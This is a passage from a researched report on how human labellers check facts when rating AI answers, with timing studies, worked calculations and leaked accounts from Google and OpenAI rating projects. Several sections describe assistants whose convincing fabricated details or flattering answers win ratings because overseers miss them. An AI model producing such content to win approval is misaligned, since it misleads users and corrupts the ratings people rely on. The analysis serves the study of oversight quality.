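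Labellers rated 59.3% of the answers to TruthfulQA questions supported and plausible but only 22.4% truthful, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible but not truthful. The share would probably be much lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA's questions are deliberately written to prompt false answers.

Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Labellers' comments suggest that they knew these claims were not literally true but ticked "supported" because the quotations matched. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* attributes the problem partly to the task. Hardly any pages explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings,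 so the model has little to quote in support of the true answer.

Cherry-picked evidence is harder to notice. Suppose that a user asks whether a herbal supplement improves sleep. The assistant says that it does and quotes a real trial in which people who took it slept forty minutes longer. The quotation is accurate and fully supports the answer. But suppose that researchers have run twenty trials of the supplement, that it does nothing, and that each trial has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The chance that at least one does so is

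$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

When trials disagree, a model that searches for a convincing quotation can often find one. A labeller who sees only that quotation has no reason to reject the answer, and would need to search for the other trials to discover the disagreement.

Supplied evidence helps labellers catch answers that go beyond their source, and requiring exact quotation prevents the model from inventing the passage. Checking an answer against this evidence does not catch errors in the source, or fiction and satire that the model has taken literally. Labellers may also mark down true answers that a short quotation cannot support. For example, to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would need a list of every president's occupations.

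### Specialist knowledge

A pharmacologist reading the sleep answer might already know about the failed trials, and would be less likely to confuse heart attacks with deaths. Specialists help most with errors like these, where the labeller has to interpret a source or know what it leaves out. They are less useful outside their field, and they still need to look up details such as page numbers and recent results.

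WebGPT's labellers usually had at least an undergraduate degree, and GopherCite's had to have one. A degree is some evidence of general education, but questions in the ELI5 collection range from microwave ovens to Bayes' theorem. DeepMind also required 85% agreement between GopherCite's labellers and its researchers, which only 24 of the first 100 candidates reached. This screening selected people who applied the definitions as the researchers did, but it could not correct any of the researchers' own factual mistakes.

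Expert judgements also need checking. For part of their work in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) used chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. They included only questions that domain experts had validated, and cited a 2025 analysis by White that found about 30% of the test's answers in those subjects were probably wrong. If a specialist answer key can contain that many errors, a single specialist's verdict on an assistant's answer can also be wrong.

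Commercial labellers may not get to choose questions within their expertise. Leaked guidelines indicate that Google restricted when they could skip specialist prompts.

### AI tools as a source

An AI tool can read long documents quickly and flag claims worth checking. In the study of summaries described earlier, a model's list of suspected errors helped annotators find many errors that the original labelling had missed. The annotators could check each suggestion against the source text. A labeller who only asks a chatbot whether an answer is true and copies its verdict skips that check.

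Labellers sometimes use AI even when no one has asked them to. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and other colleagues estimated that around 30% of workers used one when they had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

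These estimates are for one kind of writing task in 2023, so they may be a poor guide to how often labellers use AI to compare two answers. It is easy to have a chatbot write a summary, but someone choosing between answers may find it quicker to click on one than to ask a chatbot. But AI tools have since become much better and are now built into ordinary search engines. The follow-up suggests that a ban, such as the one OpenAI reportedly imposed on its contractors, would reduce AI use without ending it.

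Search engines now show AI-generated summaries, which makes it harder to separate searching the web from asking an AI. In a study of how long people take to solve questions from AI benchmarks, Alazraki and colleagues told annotators to search with Google or Bing and to be as fast as they could. Annotators could read an answer directly from the AI-generated summary at the top of the results, but could not paste the question into a chatbot.

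In practice, using a search engine can be almost the same as asking a chatbot. The study's guidelines recommended pasting most questions into the search engine, and the summary that appears may come from the same kind of model as a chatbot's reply. The stated aim was to time "a human (not an LLM)", but some of the recorded times may partly measure how quickly people read AI summaries. Researchers did check the annotators' answers and discard the times for incorrect ones. However, the annotators were solving questions with known answers, whereas people judging an assistant's replies often have no answer key.

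### How labels become circular

When a labeller uses one model to check another model's answer, the label may contain little independent information about the facts. Suppose an assistant invents a court case. The labeller searches for it and finds an AI summary, written by a model trained on similar data, that describes the case as real. The labeller approves the answer, and the reward model learns to score similar answers more highly. The label counts as human confirmation, even though both the claim and the support for it came from models that made the same error.

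The effect depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In the worked example from earlier, labellers spot a fabrication with probability $d$. Now suppose that a share $a$ of them accept an AI tool's verdict instead of making their own, and that the tool spots the fabrication with probability $c$. The overall detection rate becomes

$$d' = (1 - a)\,d + a\,c.$$

With illustrative values of $d = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$, the detection rate rises to 0.62 if the tool catches 80% of these fabrications, so using AI improves the labels. If the tool shares the assistant's blind spot and catches only 10%, the rate falls to 0.34. This is below the threshold of 0.375 in the earlier example, so the reward model would learn to favour the fabrication.

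An AI tool that is very accurate in general could still be poor at checking a particular assistant's answers if it often misses the errors that assistant makes. A tool that uses the same underlying model as the assistant may catch those errors if it looks up reliable documents, because the documents provide information that the assistant's answer did not contain. A different company's model may miss an error if both models learned the same falsehood from the web.

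Adding more labellers may not help. If three people consult the same AI summary, they are likely to agree and outvote a fourth who found the original court records. If the people who evaluate the finished assistant use the same summary, they will also miss the invented case, and the assistant's measured accuracy can rise while the case stays in its answers.

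## How long labelling takes and how long checking facts takes

Labellers can choose between two short chatbot replies in about a minute. Checking one claim takes about three minutes, even when someone else has already found the web pages, and the answers in one recent study made about eleven claims each. Labellers therefore make most preference judgements too quickly to check every claim. The shortfall depends on the length of the answers, the evidence the labeller gets and how the researchers measured the time.

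### Times for preference labels

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional labellers as they compared chatbot replies. The labellers read a conversation of three to five turns and two possible replies, then picked one or chose "neutral". A rating took an average of 57 seconds for helpfulness and 56 seconds for harmlessness. Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained the decision aloud, which brought the total to about six minutes. The labellers did no fact-checking in the extra five minutes because they were explaining a choice they had already made.

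Longer answers take longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave labellers pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document, such as a news article or a research paper. A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average, about seven minutes. Labellers had the document, so they may have spent some of this time checking the answers against it, but they also had a lot to read. WebGPT's comparisons took longer, at about ten minutes.

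Labellers for the AI company Skywork worked faster, taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair of answers, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They had to use a search engine whenever a task involved fact-checking. Ten seconds is hardly enough time to read two answers and search for facts, but AI models had already checked many of the answers, and the labeller then only had to read the answer and make the final decision.

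Experts can be quick too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work and were encouraged to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. They recorded about 242 hours over roughly 3,000 evaluations, or just under five minutes each. In half of these they compared two pieces of work, and in the other half they scored work against a list of criteria. Comparisons took less than half as long as scoring, so they averaged about three minutes or less. That seems short for reading two pieces of legal work, and it leaves little time to look up the cases they cite.

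### Times for fact-checks

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, recorded how long it takes to check the separate claims in an AI model's answers. Their questions came from misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators worked through 1,952 claims as follows:

1. Read the question and the whole answer.
2. Open up to ten web pages in a fixed order, stopping as soon as one settled the claim.
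3. Mark the claim as supported, refuted or not settled by the pages, with separate labels for opinions and garbled text.
4. Mark how important the claim was to the question.
5. Record the address of the deciding page and copy the relevant passage.

All three annotators checked every claim, making 5,856 checks in 294 hours. Each check took about three minutes, so each claim took about nine minutes of work.

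A labeller making a preference judgement could skip the last two steps and might need less than three minutes. But these annotators didn't have to search, because software had already found the pages and kept only those from approved sites. It also left out PDFs, because documents of dozens of pages would have taken the annotators too long. When a labeller checks a court ruling or a drug trial, the only good source may be a PDF.

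Searching can take much longer than reading. For *MRMR*, a test of search systems (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), experts took about ten minutes to annotate a question with supporting documents and about four minutes to validate one. These were specialist questions with images, so the times don't carry over directly to ordinary claims, but they suggest that three minutes is optimistic for a labeller who has to find sources from scratch.

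Some recorded checks are much faster. Annotators for *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) checked about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. However, the claims were fragments of short answers, and each question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. For example, "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" would count as two claims, split before "was". A sample of 100 answers contained 511 claims, so at this rate an answer of about one sentence took roughly 50 seconds to check.

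In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students worked even faster. Together they produced 10,800 labels in about six hours each, or about six seconds per label. The labels were used to test an AI judge that compared answers with an answer key, so the students probably had the key too. Much of the difference between six seconds and three minutes comes from whether the person checking has an answer key, one relevant page or ten possible pages to look through.

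### Time allowed, time spent and cost

The table gives the times for one person to judge one item. A dash means that no figure is available for comparison.

| Task and source | Time allowed | Time spent | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference labels** | | | |
| Short chatbot replies, He and colleagues | – | 56–57 seconds; about 6 minutes with a spoken explanation | – |
| Mixed pairs, many checked by AI first, Liu and colleagues | – | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–0.70 |
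| Long answers with a source document, CH-Wang and colleagues | – | 7 minutes | – |
| Answers with references, Nakano and colleagues | – | about 10 minutes | – |
| Legal work, Yang and colleagues | 20 minutes | just under 5 minutes, including scoring tasks | about $16 (estimated value) |
| **Fact-checks** | | | |
| One claim, up to ten pages supplied, Niwa and colleagues | – | 3 minutes | $2.50 |
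| One fragment of a short answer, Dentan and colleagues | – | 10 seconds | – |
| One answer, probably with a key, *Flaw or Artifact?* | – | 6 seconds | $0.02 |

Time limits and recommended times don't reliably predict how long people take. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study used, on average, about a quarter of the 20 minutes they were allowed. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelled sets of about 20 quotations for a subjective task. The researchers recommended 20 to 30 minutes per set, but the workers took 35 on average.

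The cost figures also measure different things. The $2.50 is what Niwa and colleagues paid a Japanese annotation company for each check, not what the annotator received. Yang and colleagues put a value on their lawyers' time, much of which the lawyers gave for free. Even so, at $2.50 a claim, checking two answers with 11.3 claims each would cost about $57, roughly eighty times the most that Skywork spent on a preference label.

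Checking time would add up in a large project such as InstructGPT, for which OpenAI's labellers ranked at least four answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. If the answers had averaged 11.3 claims, checking every claim once at three minutes each would have taken about 75,000 hours, or close to a full working year for each of 40 contractors. If only answers to open questions needed this kind of checking, and open questions made up 12.4% of these prompts, as they did of OpenAI's customers' prompts, each contractor would have needed about 230 hours. This would still have been expensive, but a company that cared enough about factual accuracy could have paid for it.

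### How many claims fit into ten minutes

Suppose a labeller has ten minutes to compare two answers, the limit some of Google's raters have reported. The answers in Niwa and colleagues' study contained an average of 11.3 claims, with a range of 1 to 24. At three minutes per claim, fully checking one average answer would take about 34 minutes, and checking two would take 68. In ten minutes, the labeller could check three claims and have one minute left for reading.

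If the labeller picks claims at random, the chance of checking the false one is roughly

$$d = \frac{T}{tn},$$

where $T$ is the time available for checking, $t$ is the time per claim and $n$ is the number of claims in both answers. Take two answers with 11 claims each and a single fabrication among them. Nine minutes of checking covers three of the 22 claims, so $d$ is 3/22, or about 14%. In the earlier worked example, labellers who miss the fabrication choose the detailed answer 80% of the time. The fabrication then wins about 69% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour it.

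To prevent this, $d$ has to exceed 37.5%. The labeller would need to check nine of the 22 claims, which takes 27 minutes, excluding reading time.

This calculation assumes that every check gives the right verdict, which overestimates labellers. It also assumes that they have no idea which claims to check, which underestimates them, because they can skip any claims they already know and start with any that seem odd.

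One way to allow for suspicion is to say that each time the labeller picks a claim, the false one is $s$ times as likely to attract a check as any true one. With three checks among 22 claims,

$$d = 1 - \frac{21}{21+s}\cdot\frac{20}{20+s}\cdot\frac{19}{19+s}.$$

Setting $s = 1$ makes the choice random again. If the false claim looks suspicious, $s$ is above 1. It is below 1 if the false claim looks more reliable than the vaguer claims around it, as an invented study with named authors and a precise result might.

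The next table uses the same $p = 0.8$ throughout. The values of $s$ are illustrative, because none of these timing studies measured which claims labellers choose to check.

| What the labeller checks | Chance of finding the fabrication | Comparisons the fabrication wins |
|---|---|---|
| Three random claims from both answers | 14% | 69% |
| Three from both, false claim three times as likely to attract a check | 34% | 53% |
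| Three from both, false claim one third as likely | 5% | 76% |
| Three random claims from the fabricated answer only | 27% | 58% |
| Three from the fabricated answer only, false claim three times as likely | 58% | 34% |
| One random claim from both, after seven minutes of reading | 5% | 76% |

What labellers choose to check makes a large difference. A labeller who spends all nine minutes on the answer containing the fabrication, and is fairly good at guessing which claims are false, finds the fabrication more than half the time. That is enough to make the reward model score the cautious answer higher. Labels made within a ten-minute limit can therefore be good, but they depend on labellers' instincts about what to check, which are least useful when a fabrication sounds convincing.

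The last row shows how long reading takes. CH-Wang and colleagues' labellers needed about seven minutes to compare two long answers. If a labeller with a ten-minute limit takes as long, they have time left for one check. Comparing answers that come without a source document may take less than seven minutes, but comparing two answers with 11 claims each probably takes more than one minute.

### Checking only the important claims

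A labeller who is short of time could check only the claims that directly answer the question. These made up about a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' study, or nearly three per answer. Checking them would take about 17 minutes per pair of answers instead of 68. This rule makes sense if the aim is to protect the user from a wrong answer to the question.

A labeller who checked only the claims that directly answer the question would still miss most of the errors. Of the 250 claims that the annotators found to be false, 180 were supporting details or irrelevant remarks. About 14% of the claims that directly answered the question were false, nearly the same as for the supporting details, so a labeller can't assume that the details are more likely to be true. Fabricated studies and statistics often appear as supporting details because they are meant to back up the main claim. If the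 main claim were true, the labeller would approve the answer even if it cited an invented study.

Some answers contain more than one false claim. The 250 false claims came from 170 answers, about 1.5 each. This isn't an estimate of how often current assistants make mistakes, because the questions concerned misleading information and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. If two of the 22 claims in a pair are false, three random checks find at least one 26% of the time. But if each answer contains one of the two, finding only one can lead the labeller to choose the other answer, which is just as wrong.

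### Claims that take longer than average

The time per claim probably varied widely around the three-minute average. Annotators could stop at the first page that settled a claim, so an easy claim might take only one page. For 29% of claims, the supplied pages did not settle the claim, and annotators presumably had to look through every page. If the other claims took a minute and a half each, these would have taken about six and a half minutes each. The minute and a half is a guess, but with any similar split, a labeller could run out of time after one or two difficult claims.

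A claim that cites an invented study is likely to be slow to check. Under Niwa and colleagues' definitions, it would usually count as "not enough information" instead of "refuted", even after a full check. If labellers give such claims the benefit of the doubt, more time won't raise $d$ for this kind of fabrication unless they are also told to treat a reference they can't find as a serious fault.

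### Why recorded times can mislead

Researchers usually remove breaks from their timing data, which can also remove time spent checking facts. He and colleagues left out every pause longer than 30 seconds. Their software recorded clicks, scrolling and mouse movements in the labelling window, so a labeller who spent two minutes searching in another tab would probably have looked idle. The average of just under a minute is a good measure of active work in that window, but it isn't evidence that labellers looked nothing up.

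Dropping unusually long times has a similar effect. CH-Wang and colleagues removed items whose times were more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median, where the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data. If the median is six minutes and the middle half of the times runs from five to eight minutes, the upper cut-off is 10.5 minutes. A labeller who reads for six minutes and checks two claims for three minutes each takes 12, so the cut-off removes this careful comparison as well as any long breaks. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records of more than 30 minutes from their timing. Some were surely breaks, but a lawyer who looked up every case could also have taken that long.

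Skywork's team gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs when the labeller couldn't decide which answer was better. This is a reasonable way to build a clean dataset, but it removes some of the pairs that would take longest to resolve. A time limit based on Skywork's figures would give labellers enough time for the pairs the team kept, but possibly not for the ones it discarded.

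## What leaked documents and workers say about commercial labelling

Companies rarely publish the deadlines they set for labellers. Most public evidence about those deadlines comes from leaked documents and labellers who talk to journalists, and much of it concerns Google and OpenAI. Both companies get labellers through outside firms and have them judge answers that make factual claims.

### Rating Bard in 2023

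In 2023, thousands of people at outsourcing firms such as Appen and Accenture worked on Bard, the Google chatbot that came before Gemini. Some earned as little as $14 an hour. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), published by Bloomberg and reprinted by Fortune, drew on internal documents and interviews with six of Google's contract workers. According to the article, raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, and they judged answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise.

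The annotators in the Japanese study took about three minutes to check one claim, even with the web pages already in front of them. A rater with a three-minute deadline could look up one fact at most, and would have no time left to read the answer. But three minutes was the shortest deadline, so it may have applied only to short answers or simple tasks.

Google's guidelines for rating helpfulness also asked for fairly light checking. Raters considered how specific, current and coherent an answer was, and checked that it contained nothing inaccurate or misleading. They could do this check from what they already knew or with a quick web search, and Google told them they did not need to do "a rigorous fact check".

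In one example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" gave the release date of his film *Moonwalker* as 1983 instead of 1988. In its guidelines, Google called the mistake minor in the context of the question. That seems right for a single answer, since the wrong date for one film will hardly mislead someone who wants to know who Jackson was. But raters also looked for specificity, so an assistant trained on such ratings could gain by adding a precise detail and lose little when the detail is wrong. In the Japanese study, most of the false claims were supporting details or irrelevant remarks, which a rater following this example might also treat as minor.

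Google did have raters check evidence in other tasks. *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, Popular Science's retelling of the Bloomberg story, describes a task in which raters received a question, an AI answer, and a few target sentences with their sources. Google warned them that the answers might misrepresent the evidence or add information that was not in it. Popular Science also quotes the instruction that raters did not need to do a rigorous fact check, but leaves out that it applied to helpfulness ratings, which makes the rule look broader than it was. Google told Bloomberg that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation.

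Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, said an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. In May 2023, Stackhouse had written to the US Congress that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". In June, Appen dismissed six workers, who filed a complaint alleging that it had fired them for organising. They got their jobs back the same month.

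The Bard raters could contact Google directly only through a comments box on each task. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers could use a chat room to ask the researchers about unclear cases. A Bard rater who was unsure whether a wrong date was a minor error had to guess or use some of the time allowed for the task to look for a similar example in the guidelines.

### Rating Gemini in 2024 and 2025

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, began rating Google's AI products in 2023 with 25 "super raters", some of whom had specialist knowledge. It later had almost 2,000 super raters. Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*.

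One worker said that in a typical task she read a prompt and two possible responses, chose the response that fitted the guidelines better, and rated any violations. She also rated responses for factuality (whether they were true) and groundedness (whether they cited accurate sources).

Another rater, who joined in early 2024, said that about six months later her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

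Halving the time limit cuts the time left for checking by more than half, because reading takes just as long. If a rater compares two 500-word responses and reads 250 words a minute, reading takes four minutes. The table keeps the other assumptions of the earlier ten-minute example, in which the rater checks random claims from both responses and spends three minutes on each claim.

| Timer | Left after reading | Claims checked | Chance of checking the false claim | Comparisons the fabrication wins |
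|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 8 | 36% | 51% |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 3 | 14% | 69% |
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 | 9% | 73% |

The two answers come out almost even when raters have 30 minutes, but the fabricated one comes out clearly ahead when they have 15. Five hundred words may well contain more than 11 claims, which would make the results in all three rows worse, but raters who recognise some of the claims or have good instincts about what to check would do better than these results.

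Rachael Sawyer told Bansal that she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. By then she had moved from a mix of tasks to moderating violent and sexual content, so the ten-minute limit may not have applied to fact-checking.

Some pressure came from supervisors rather than a timer. Rebecca Jackson-Artis joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024 and had less than a week of training. She said managers first told her to put quality before quantity, but within days were asking why a task had taken her an hour. Two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Besides rating answers, she entered information herself, including details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. If Google used that text for training, any mistakes in it could affect the model directly rather than through preference labels.

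### The rule against skipping

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its rule for GlobalLogic's raters on prompts outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions. Under the old rule, raters were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but should rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing or the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

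One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to "someone better". Google replied that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because it asked raters to rate only what they understood, and a person with no medical training can still judge the formatting of a medical answer.

This reply is reasonable if Google keeps the rater's note with the rating and ignores that rater's view of the facts. It works less well when raters choose which of two answers is better overall. Suppose one answer recommends the correct dose of a blood pressure drug in a dense paragraph, and another recommends double that dose in a neat table. A rater who understands only the formatting will prefer the table. If the note gets lost, that rater's choice looks the same as one made by a pharmacist.

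Raters' accounts also suggest that some raters did not get the rule as Google described it. One super rater told Bansal that he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, although he knew nothing about either. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, GlobalLogic's contractors assessed answers for truthfulness, among other things.

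Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had just released, as a way to check model responses. The benchmark measures only whether a supplied text supports the answer, so it wouldn't catch a wrong dose in an answer written without a source text.

### When two raters disagree

GlobalLogic gave the same item to more than one rater, and raters who disagreed met to agree on an answer. One rater said that in these meetings "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their rating.

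Such meetings can raise accuracy if the person who found the error tends to win the argument. Suppose that each of two raters independently spots a fabrication with probability $d$, and that when only one of them has spotted it, that person persuades the other with probability $m$. After the meeting, the pair rejects the fabrication with probability

$$d' = d^2 + 2d(1-d)m.$$

This is higher than $d$ only if $m$ is above one half. With $d = 0.4$, a pair in which the better-informed rater wins 80% of disagreements catches about 54% of fabrications. If the more forceful rater always wins, and forcefulness is unrelated to having checked the facts, $m$ is one half and the pair catches 40%, the same as one rater alone. The recorded ratings would still agree perfectly, so an outsider could mistake them for two independent confirmations.

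A rater who has found a page showing that the court case doesn't exist should usually win the argument by sharing it. But a rater who only suspects that the case is invented, having had no time to check before the timer ran out, has little evidence to persuade a confident colleague.

### What Google's ratings could affect

Google has repeatedly said that ratings do not directly affect its models. In 2023 it told Bloomberg that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", but also that they provided more precise feedback "to improve these models". In 2024 and 2025 it described ratings as one of the things that, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems are working.

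Ratings used only to measure models, not to train them, can still influence which model is released. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company is choosing between two versions of an assistant. The first invents facts in 10% of its answers and the second in 5%. The first version's inventions are more convincing, so raters catch 20% of them, compared with 60% of the second version's. The raters therefore record errors in 2% of the first version's answers and 3% of the second's. A company that relied on these ratings would release the first version, even though it invents facts twice as often.

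The word "directly" also does not rule out using the ratings for training, since a company could say that ratings used to train a reward model influence the assistant only indirectly. Google has not said whether it uses these ratings that way, though it did train LaMDA on labellers' work.

Google's statements are about ratings, but raters also wrote text. At Accenture, according to Alba, workers wrote creative answers for Bard, from poems to computer code, and had to file as many as they could each day. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarises a WIRED report about GlobalLogic, describes super raters editing and rewriting Gemini's responses and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. It also repeats an allegation that Google's AI is learning from the raters' work. Raters told Bloomberg that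 they didn't know where their feedback went, so their belief that they were training a model isn't strong evidence that they were, though they may be right.

### OpenAI's Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published documents and workers' accounts from a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. As Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, explains, a contractor works in three stages:

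1. Read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. A summary of the user's earlier requests sometimes appears above it.
2. Summarise what the user seems to want.
3. Rate and critique several responses that ChatGPT generated.

Contractors rate the responses from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which is based on the 404 Media article.

Most of the reported criteria concern manner. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to flatter users less, use fewer emojis, avoid "AI-speak" and stop pretending to be human. For example, ChatGPT can say that it found some information, but not that it has experience as a chef. One guide also describes an excellent response, which shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives "helpful and accurate assistance", and is clear, natural and suitably warm.

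Accuracy is therefore one of the criteria, but contractors may do little to check it. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, another retelling of the 404 Media article, says that Project Lily does not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams probably grade it. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI asks contractors to value accuracy but not to research it. None of the three stages is dedicated to checking facts.

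Some of the rules on tone may still improve accuracy. When a response praises a user's mistaken theory, a contractor who marks it down for flattery also discourages the false claim. But a restrained response that cites an invented study breaks none of these rules, and removing emojis and gushing praise may even make the invention more convincing.

OpenAI could correct for this by combining Lily's ratings with a separate score for accuracy. In the earlier worked example, when labellers spot 20% of fabrications, the fabrication gets a score advantage of 0.58. A penalty greater than 0.58 would remove that advantage if the separate check caught the fabrication. Whether Lily's light checking matters therefore depends largely on what else OpenAI does, which it has not published in comparable detail.

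### Contractors who use AI or don't try

Eight days after the Project Lily article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. These projects can involve more than ten thousand people. All three contractors said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said that companies had removed people for it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

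The ban covers more than chatbots. A document for people who review other contractors' work also rules out the writing tool Grammarly, AI translation and software that claims to detect AI text, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers have to judge the overall pattern themselves and must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. They look for signs such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work.

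Penalising very fast work could encourage contractors to spend longer checking facts, though they might simply wait before clicking. Stackhouse described the opposite pressure at Appen, where he said the system flagged people for being slow. But the other signs mostly concern writing style, so this method is better at catching someone who pastes in a chatbot's critique than someone who asks a chatbot which answer is right and clicks on it. The removals therefore don't show how many contractors use AI, and neither do the earlier estimates for crowdworkers.

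A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either rated at random or deliberately chose the worst response. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. They are probably right, at least if few others do the same. If a fabrication would win a share $w$ of honest comparisons and a share $r$ of raters choose at random, it wins

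$$w' = (1-r)\,w + \frac{r}{2}.$$

Random choices move the result closer to an even split but can never reverse it. If the fabrication wins 40% of honest comparisons and one rater in ten chooses at random, it wins 41%. If one in ten deliberately reverses their choice instead, it wins 42%. More than half of the raters would have to do this for the reward model to score the fabrication higher.

Time pressure can do much more damage than cheating because it pushes many raters in the same direction. In the same example, if tighter deadlines lower the share of honest raters who spot the fabrication from 50% to 20%, the fabrication wins 64% of comparisons. A company that removes cheats but sets short deadlines may therefore leave the larger problem in place.

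### Expert platforms

Two of the contractors in Cox's second article worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI and presents them as experts. Mercor confirmed the ban on language models and said it immediately removes anyone it finds has used one. Mercor also handles payments for Project Lily, and a firm called Crossing Hurdles does some of the recruiting, according to IBTimes Australia. One Lily contractor said the work paid more than $50 an hour, over twice the $21 starting rate for GlobalLogic's super raters.

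Higher pay should attract people who know more, and an expert may spot a wrong drug dose without looking it up. But higher pay also makes each minute of checking more expensive. At $50 an hour, a three-minute check costs $2.50, so checking all 22 claims in a pair of answers would cost $55, compared with about $18 at the $16 an hour paid to GlobalLogic's generalist raters. A company that pays for experts therefore has a stronger reason to limit how long they spend on each answer.

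Higher pay does not guarantee clear instructions either. The same contractor called the work repetitive and said that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. A rater at GlobalLogic also complained that guidelines changed too quickly for people to apply them consistently. When an instruction about accuracy changes halfway through a project, the labels from before and after the change measure different things, and the reward model may be unable to distinguish them.

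### A survey of US data workers

For the Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union's Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. They report that many of these workers had an "average estimated time" for each task, and that more than half of those who had one felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had not had adequate training.

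These figures come from a union that campaigns for the workers, so dissatisfied people may have been more likely to take part. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, which is a guess, the 87% would correspond to about 69% of the workforce, and a result of 50% to only 25%. Most workers would still have experienced poor training, whereas estimates that are too short might affect only a minority, so the finding on training is more reliable.

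The survey also covered work other than judging chatbots. One participant, for example, rated search quality for Google. Workers' feeling that they had too little time also doesn't show how many errors they missed, since a careful worker may feel rushed by a time estimate that a careless one finds generous.

Low pay adds to the pressure. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid while no tasks were available. If a company paid $15 an hour for the estimated time rather than the time actually spent, a task estimated at five minutes would pay $1.25. A worker who spent another six minutes checking two claims would earn the same $1.25 for 11 minutes' work, or about $6.80 an hour.

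### How representative these accounts are

The leaked rules are the strongest part of this evidence. Journalists saw the documents behind the guideline on fact checks, the rule against skipping and the ban on AI, and Google and Mercor responded without denying that the rules existed. Only one rater reported the cut from 30 minutes to 15, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Her account is plausible because several colleagues also described tighter deadlines, but it may apply only to her project.

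People who contact a journalist or join a campaign are probably unhappier than their colleagues. All ten of the raters Bansal interviewed, from a workforce that had once numbered almost 2,000, were disillusioned with their jobs. But one recruit who worked on Google's chatbot told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that he found it exciting to be part of how "information is sourced and framed". Ten interviews also cannot establish the usual time limit for all of Google's AI workers, who may have numbered as many as 12,000 across seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025) by someone who worked with GlobalLogic's raters.

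None of these reports compares models built with ratings made under different time limits, so none can show that a shorter limit made an assistant less accurate. Public failures don't show this either. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews told one user to put glue on pizza and another to eat rocks. A GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that he and his colleagues weren't surprised, because they had seen plenty of strange output from the models. If raters had already marked such answers as wrong, more time would not have prevented the failures.

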